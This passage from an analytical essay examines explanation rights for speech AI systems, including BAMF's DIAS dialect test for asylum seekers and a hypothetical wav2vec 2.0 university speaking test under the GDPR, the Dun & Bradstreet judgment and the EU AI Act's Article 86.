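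The argument that explanations help people know how to act is weaker here than in other areas. A rejected borrower who learns that her debts were too high can pay them off and apply again, but an asylum seeker can't be expected to change her accent. A dishonest applicant could also use a list of telltale sounds to practise. That risk gives BAMF a legitimate reason not to publish every detail, although it could still show the details to a lawyer or an independent linguist in confidence.

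Some information would help honest applicants without making the test easy to cheat. People often speak more formally to officials than at home, so the interpreter could explain why applicants should speak naturally. Officials could also ask applicants before the recording where they have lived. An applicant who had spent five years in another country could then mention it before it looked like an excuse.

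The argument from respect applies even when DIAS is right. The woman can't take her application to a competing asylum office, and a refusal could send her back to danger. If an official doesn't believe her, she deserves to hear reasons that he understands and is prepared to defend. He should be able to explain why the DIAS result outweighs her account of her life, and for that he mainly needs error rates and some knowledge of Arabic dialects. Telling her that the software classified her speech as Iraqi isn't enough if he doesn't know how reliable it is, and neither is a technically perfect account of the i-vector.

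### Comparing DIAS with a linguist

Switzerland and seven EU countries, including Germany, have used language analysis to determine where asylum seekers come from. Outside Germany, people rather than software do this work, and they can't fully explain their judgements either. A linguist may recognise an accent within seconds and only then look for the sounds they recognised it by.

John Zerilli, Alistair Knott and colleagues make this point about decisions in general in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They argue that people hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. We expect a person to justify a decision by giving her reasons, not by describing what her neurons were doing. Zerilli and colleagues think algorithms should give similar explanations, and that demanding details of their inner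 workings often asks too much.

In *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that algorithms should sometimes be more transparent than people, because everyday reasons can leave out something important about how a system works. DIAS could be an example. A linguist might confuse two neighbouring dialects, an error other linguists can anticipate, but she is unlikely to mistake noise on the line for an Iraqi accent. An i-vector system might make the second mistake, and a list of plausible-sounding reasons wouldn't reveal it.

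However, DIAS reports fall short even when held to the same standard as a linguist's analysis. A linguist can name the sounds and words that support her conclusion, and a second linguist can check them. She may not know what first gave her the impression, but others can challenge her evidence. A lawyer can also ask whether her conclusion would change if the applicant had grown up with an Iraqi grandmother. A DIAS report is a list of dialects with percentages, so it can't be checked or questioned in these ways.

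Zerilli and colleagues' argument is stronger if the alternative to DIAS is informal judgment rather than a linguist's analysis. BAMF commissions a separate language analysis only in exceptional cases, when serious doubts about someone's nationality remain after the interview. Without DIAS, officials might rely on their own impressions or on an interpreter's remark about an accent. Nobody measures how often these judgments are wrong, and they may never appear in the file.

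Software makes it possible to run the same test on thousands of recordings and calculate an error rate for each dialect. This is an advantage over human judgement, but applicants benefit only if BAMF publishes the results. The consistency is also a risk, because a flaw in DIAS affects applicants in every branch office, while a biased linguist affects only her own cases.

### Replacing DIAS with a self-supervised model

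The EU's asylum agency is planning a shared language test over ten years, with software for the initial check and human analysts for follow-up. Manzotti expects the software to draw heavily on DIAS. Developers could instead fine-tune a self-supervised model on recordings of known dialects, and that model might well be more accurate.

If the new model were right 95% of the time instead of 85%, it would contradict 45 of 900 truthful applicants instead of 135. That would spare 90 people false suspicion, which would help them more than any explanation of DIAS could. Anyone who thinks courts should trust well-tested voice comparison systems would have good reason to prefer the new model, provided the tests used realistic calls and covered border dialects.

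Applicants would also lose less transparency than one might expect, because they don't currently receive the phoneme statistics. BAMF could keep calculating them alongside the new model and give them to linguists. The statistics wouldn't explain the new model's output, since it might rely on something else, but they would be useful as separate evidence about how the applicant speaks.

The 45 people whom the new model wrongly contradicted might be in a more difficult position than before. In the example with 100 untruthful applicants, only about a third of the contradicted applicants would be telling the truth, down from about three fifths. Officials would have good reason to trust the reports more, so a truthful applicant would find it harder to convince them that hers was wrong. Better accuracy would therefore mean that fewer people need to challenge a result, but it would also make it more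 important that they have a way to do so.

A self-supervised model could also learn shortcuts. If the Iraqi and Levantine training recordings came from different collections, the model might tell the phone lines apart instead of the dialects, much as the dementia detectors learned to use background noise. Developers could test for this by checking whether the model can still label recordings from the pauses alone.

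Recordings from BAMF's own phones would make such shortcuts less likely. The Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz in der Migrationsverwaltung* (2026), a bill from August, would allow authorities to train AI systems on personal data they collected for asylum procedures. It would also require them to make sure that they neither create nor use discriminatory algorithms.

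To train a dialect model on these recordings, however, someone would have to label each one with the correct dialect. Using the country of origin that BAMF accepted in the end as the label could carry DIAS's mistakes into the new model. If DIAS had led an official to record the woman from Deir ez-Zor as Iraqi, the model would learn that people who speak like her come from Iraq, and a test with labels from the same source would count this mistake as correct. To avoid this, BAMF could ask linguists to label the recordings without seeing DIAS's results or the final decisions.

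## The European right to an explanation applied to speech decisions

EU law gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations make about them using software. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for the logic behind a fully automated decision. Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act adds a right to learn what part a high-risk system played in a decision, even if a person made the final choice. Neither law prescribes a technical method. Most of the methods in the earlier sections would not give an adequate explanation to someone whose speech a self-supervised model had assessed, either because they don't address that person's case or because nobody can yet be sure that their results are true.

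Suppose a woman from Lagos who has spoken English all her life applies for a master's programme in English at a public university in Vienna. She takes an online speaking test and answers five questions for two minutes each. The company behind the test fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 on recordings that human examiners had graded, and its software gives her 54 points out of 100. The university's admissions system automatically refuses everyone below 60, so nobody listens to her answers. (All the scores in this example are invented.)

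### Automated decisions under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are still allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions has to include suitable safeguards.

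Articles 13 and 14 require the controller, the organisation responsible for the data, to tell people about such decisions when it obtains their data. Article 15 lets people ask for the same information later. The controller must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and explain what the decision could mean for the person.

The university's automatic refusal almost certainly falls under Article 22. This would be less clear if an admissions officer signed each refusal after looking at the score. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the EU's highest court held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, this applies when a third party "draws strongly" on the score to decide about a contract. The speaking score could also count as an automated decision, and the testing company would then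 owe the applicant an explanation. But a place at a public university isn't an ordinary contract, so the comparison is uncertain.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, because the regulation mentions one only in its non-binding preamble. The Court of Justice of the European Union changed this with its judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet (D&B). When she asked how D&B had made the assessment, D&B told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score showing very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal.

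An expert for the Viennese court that handled CK's case wanted D&B to disclose the data it had used, its formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted D&B to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information.

The Court of Justice did not adopt this list. It held that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. A company must give this explanation even when its system is complex. D&B had to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, concisely and intelligibly, so that she could understand which of her data it had used. Sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough.

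For profiling like D&B's, the Court added that the Viennese court could accept, but did not have to require, an account of how much the result would have changed if the personal data had been different. The Court also held that if D&B's real assessment differed from the score it had sent CK, the company had to explain the difference.

D&B had argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the judgment, a company that makes this claim has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person can see. National law can't impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets.

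The part about formulas applies to speech models. The testing company could send the applicant wav2vec 2.0's roughly 95 million weights, or the 276 million numbers that its twelve transformer layers produce for ten minutes of speech, but neither would help her understand why she got 54.

She would get more use out of a copy of her personal data, which the GDPR also entitles her to. This includes the recording, which might reveal a failing microphone. The expert's idea of comparing her with other people would be harder with speech than with credit, because removing the names from other applicants' recordings doesn't make their voices anonymous. The company might have to give those recordings to the authority or the court instead of to her.

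### Speech systems that the AI Act bans or regulates

The AI Act classifies systems mainly by their intended use. A system is high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III, or if it belongs to a product that falls under the safety laws in Annex I and needs an assessment by an outside body. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for both groups. The table applies the amended rules to speech.

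| Use of speech | Status | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking test for university admission | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Speaking test that assigns students to a course level | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Pronunciation practice that doesn't count towards a grade | Not high-risk | – |
| Inferring the emotions of employees or students | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
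| Recognising the emotions of customers on the phone | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Judging truthfulness from the voice in visa interviews | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Finding known speakers in media archives | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Parkinson's detector in a medical device that needs outside assessment | High-risk | 2 August 2028 |

Several of these examples come from the AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission's help site for the law. Its *Education and vocational training* page covers admission, placement and pronunciation practice, and its *Biometrics* page covers media archives. The examples are based on guidelines that aren't binding and were still a draft in May 2026.

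According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company can't avoid the high-risk category just by writing "not for admissions" in its terms of service if its advertising promotes that use. A university that turned a pronunciation app into an admission test could itself acquire the legal duties of a provider, the Act's term for the company that puts a system on the market.

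Some systems with a listed use are exempt because they only prepare a decision. The Service Desk gives the example of software that organises application files, including by processing speech. A program that transcribes the applicant's answers shouldn't be exempt on the same grounds when a human examiner grades from the transcript, because if the recogniser made more mistakes with a Nigerian accent, those mistakes could lower her grade.

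The ban on emotion recognition means that some of the people in earlier sections wouldn't need an explanation in the EU. An employer can't mark down a call-centre employee because software found that she sounded negative, even if the employer can explain the result. If the speaking test also rated how nervous the applicant sounded, that part would probably be illegal too.

Customers have less protection than employees. CX Today's *Could Your Contact Center's Sentiment Tool Break EU Rules?* describes software that flags a bank customer with a shaky voice as "frustrated". Such software is legal, but companies have had to tell people about it since 2 August 2026, as Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* explains.

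The Act defines emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, so a program that processes only transcripts falls outside the definition. A wav2vec 2.0 model that processes audio is probably covered, even if its predictions depend partly on the words, as they did in the models that Wagner and colleagues tested. A company that describes such a model as analysing "tone" could therefore comply with the duty to inform customers and still mislead them.

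Voice comparison in criminal cases is hard to place in the biometrics category. Statewatch's *Annex I*, which reprints Annex III, lists remote biometric identification but excludes systems that only confirm that someone is who she claims to be. A suspect doesn't claim to be the anonymous caller in a recording, so the exclusion doesn't fit. But comparing one suspect with one recording also differs from searching an archive for a voice.

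### When Article 86 starts to apply

Article 86 of the AI Act applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. The affected person must also consider the decision harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation then owes her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken" (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*, consolidated text). *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung* (Stanciu, 2025) calls this the only right the Act gives affected people.

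Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be fully automated, but it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It would therefore matter most to the applicant if an admissions officer had weighed her score against her university grades, since the GDPR might not cover that decision.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies only to Annex III systems, excluding those for critical infrastructure. A patient flagged by a Parkinson's detector could not rely on it if the detector was high-risk only because it was a medical device. She might not be able to rely on the GDPR either, because a doctor normally makes the diagnosis. Her legal right to an explanation could be weaker than a refused student's, although the consequences for her may be more serious.

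Article 86 formally applies from 2 August 2026, though the starting date is less clear than it looks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus did not change the Act's general date of 2 August 2026. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III for high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

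But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 6, which makes Annex III systems high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. The right to an explanation therefore probably has no practical effect until 2 December 2027. Article 6 also contains the exemptions for preparatory tasks, and without them nobody can determine which Annex III uses count as high-risk. One could still argue that the right already exists, because Annex III lists the systems and the legislators could have postponed Article 86 too.

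Even then, the right may not cover older systems. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators of high-risk systems on the market before the new date only if the design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption isn't limited to particular duties, so on a literal reading it covers Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

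If the company had launched its speaking test in 2026, a private college could therefore keep using it after 2027 without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. The exemption also covers later copies of the same type and model. The exemption might discourage the company from fixing a shortcut, because a significant change to the design would make all the duties apply. It is unclear whether retraining the same design with a different random seed would count as such a change.

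The GDPR has no such gap, so for now the applicant would have to rely on it. The Commission has also proposed amending the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that those amendments were still under negotiation.

### What each method could tell the applicant

Article 13 of the AI Act, which is separate from Article 13 of the GDPR, covers the information that the testing company must give the university. A high-risk system must be transparent enough for the university to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, the conditions that can affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, the system's performance for particular groups of people. This duty also starts on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems.

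Neither law mentions layer profiles or heat maps, so the table can only estimate how useful each method would be for each duty.

| Method | Notice before the test (GDPR 13–14) | Explanation of the refusal (GDPR 15) | Instructions for the university (AI Act 13) | Main elements of the decision (AI Act 86) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer profile | No | No | Background at most | No |
| Probe | No | No | Suggests groups to test | No |
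| Input corruption | Checks whether the notice is true | Partly, with controls | Yes, for noise and similar conditions | Partly, with controls |
| Word-level attribution | No | Readable but possibly wrong | No | Readable but possibly wrong |
| Named features | Yes | Yes, if they determine the score | Yes | Yes, if they determine the score |

A layer profile is the same for every applicant, so it can't explain this woman's result.

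If a probe finds information about accents in the model's vectors, the company should check whether the test is less accurate for some accents, and the university would need to know the answer. To find out whether this applicant's accent affected her score, the company could delete that information from her vectors and see whether her score changes more than it does after random deletions.

Input corruption is useful before anyone takes the test. The company might want to announce that its system rates pronunciation, fluency and vocabulary, but wav2vec 2.0 learned to imitate examiners' grades, so the company can't know whether that is true without checking the model. If the model could still predict the grades from recordings with all the speech removed, the announcement would be false or at least seriously incomplete.

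The same method can provide evidence about one applicant. If her answers scored 66 in a neutral synthetic voice, and that voice raised other applicants' scores by only two points on average, the way she sounded probably lowered her score by about ten points.

Word-level attribution would produce the most convenient letter, in which the company could write that she lost three points on the word "entrepreneurship". She would understand this at once and could play back the word. But fluency and pronunciation don't depend on particular words, so an equally accurate copy of the test might attribute the loss to a different word, as Shen and colleagues' experiment suggests.

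Named features fit the legal duties best if the score really comes from them. An additive model might calculate the applicant's result like this:

score = 70 − 9 (long pauses) − 5 (slow speech) − 4 (unclear consonants) + 2 (vocabulary) = 54

The company could put this into a short letter, and she could have someone measure her pauses again. It could also describe the same four factors to every applicant in advance. However, such a model might agree less well with the examiners than wav2vec 2.0 does. The company also could not keep wav2vec 2.0 and print the four measurements next to its score, because the measurements might not be what determined the score, as with the CoLMbo-SV reports on voice comparison.

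The university could meet part of Article 86 without any interpretability research. To explain the system's role, it would have to tell the applicant that the software graded her, that the pass mark was 60 and whether anyone listened to her answers. The "main elements of the decision" are harder to explain, because in an automatic refusal the score is the only element, and telling her that she was refused because she scored 54 is hardly a meaningful explanation.

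### "You would have passed if your voice had been different"

The Court's suggestion about different data resembles a proposal by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017). A counterfactual explanation describes a small change that would have led to a different decision, such as "You would have got the loan if your income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000." Nobody has to understand the model's internals to produce one. Wachter and colleagues want these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time.

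To find a counterfactual, they look for altered data x′ that minimise:

loss = λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered data, y′ is the output the person wanted, and d is the distance between the altered data and the original data x. Raising λ forces the output closer to y′. For data in tables, d is the sum of the changes in all the columns, each divided by a measure of how much that column normally varies.

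For the applicant, y′ is 60 and x is a recording with 9.6 million samples. The closest recording that passes would probably be her own with very faint noise added, which is the kind of input researchers call an adversarial example. The company could truthfully tell her that she would have passed if millions of samples had been slightly different, but she wouldn't hear the difference.

A useful counterfactual has to change something that people can name. Suppose the company edits her recording in several ways and runs the test again:

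| Change to the recording | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 54 |
| Pauses half as long | 58 |
| Speech 15% faster | 57 |
| Shorter pauses and faster speech | 61 |
| Pitch four semitones lower | 62 |
| American accent | 68 |

These results have an advantage over a heat map because anyone with access to the model can repeat the edits and get the same scores. But the edits may change more than the feature they target. Software that gives her an American accent could also alter her rhythm or remove background noise, and either might have raised the score. Shortening pauses is less likely to change other features. Yet if she actually spoke 15% faster, her consonants might become less clear, so she might not get the score of 61.

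She may also be unable to make the change. She can practise pausing less, though someone with a stammer may not be able to. Speaking four semitones lower for ten minutes would be a strain, and a new accent can take years to learn, if an adult can learn it at all. A borrower may also find it difficult to raise his income, but her voice is part of her body and her accent is a sign of where she grew up.

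Even when a change is possible, it may be unfair to ask for it. Pausing less is a reasonable request in a test of fluency. Pitch has nothing to do with how well someone speaks English, so the result for lower pitch suggests that the test is biased against higher voices, and therefore mostly against women. The accent result is similar. The applicant already speaks English fluently, and advising her to sound American would amount to telling her to hide that she comes from Nigeria.

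The company shouldn't present these two results as advice, but she needs them more than the others if she wants to contest the refusal. The company could abuse this by truthfully telling her to pause less without mentioning pitch or accent. The Court did not specify which variations a company must disclose. A data protection authority could address this by expecting companies to disclose the results of a fixed set of edits for every refused applicant, including some that should not affect a language score.

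### How faithful the explanation has to be

On the most lenient reading of the law, the company only has to give the applicant an intelligible account of the main factors. The Court rejected formulas and step-by-step descriptions, and it referred to guidelines under which controllers should find "simple ways" to tell people the reasons or criteria. Article 86 also requires only the main elements. Post-hoc methods can already provide such an account. For example, a list of the three words that lowered the applicant's score the most would be short, clear and specific to her.

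The problem with this reading is that D&B's statement about "equal weighting" was also intelligible, yet the Court required the company to explain the procedure it had actually applied. The Court tied the right to people's ability to contest the decision, and repeated in its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The European consumer association BEUC (2026) asks the same of Article 86 in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making*. The applicant can't effectively challenge her refusal by disputing a word that had no effect on it.

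On this stricter reading, the reasons must be faithful to how the model reached its decision, and feature attribution can't yet guarantee that for speech. Because a model's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining its decisions, a company that couldn't find out why its model gave a certain score might have to stop using it for automatic refusals. The Court did not rule that, and didn't need to in D&B's case, since the company could presumably have explained its credit score.

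Both laws can also be read as setting no clear technical standard. The Court noted that the word for "meaningful" stresses usefulness in some languages and importance or relevance in others, and it treated these meanings as complementary. It did not define how closely an explanation must match the model or how to measure the match. A developer can't tell from the judgment whether an agreement of 0.6 between copies of a classifier is enough, or whether agreement between copies matters at all.

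The words "actually applied" make it hard for the company to defend an explanation it has no good reason to believe, however clear it is. But there is no technical standard, so a true but coarse explanation may be acceptable. "The way you sounded lowered your score more than your choice of words did" is easier to confirm than a heat map of ten minutes of speech, but the applicant couldn't tell from it whether the problem was her accent, her pauses or her microphone. She would need a more specific explanation to contest the result, and the company would need evidence for each added detail.

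Data protection authorities could turn this into a practical requirement. For each reason in its letter, the company would have to show that changing that factor changes the score clearly more than a similar but irrelevant edit does. Authorities have the power to obtain all the information they need for their work, so they could repeat the test on the model itself without the company having to publish trade secrets.

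If the company couldn't support any specific reason for her score, the applicant could still use the GDPR's other safeguards, such as human intervention. An examiner could regrade her ten minutes of speech and give reasons she could dispute. That might help her more than an explanation of the 54, as long as the examiner hadn't seen that score first.
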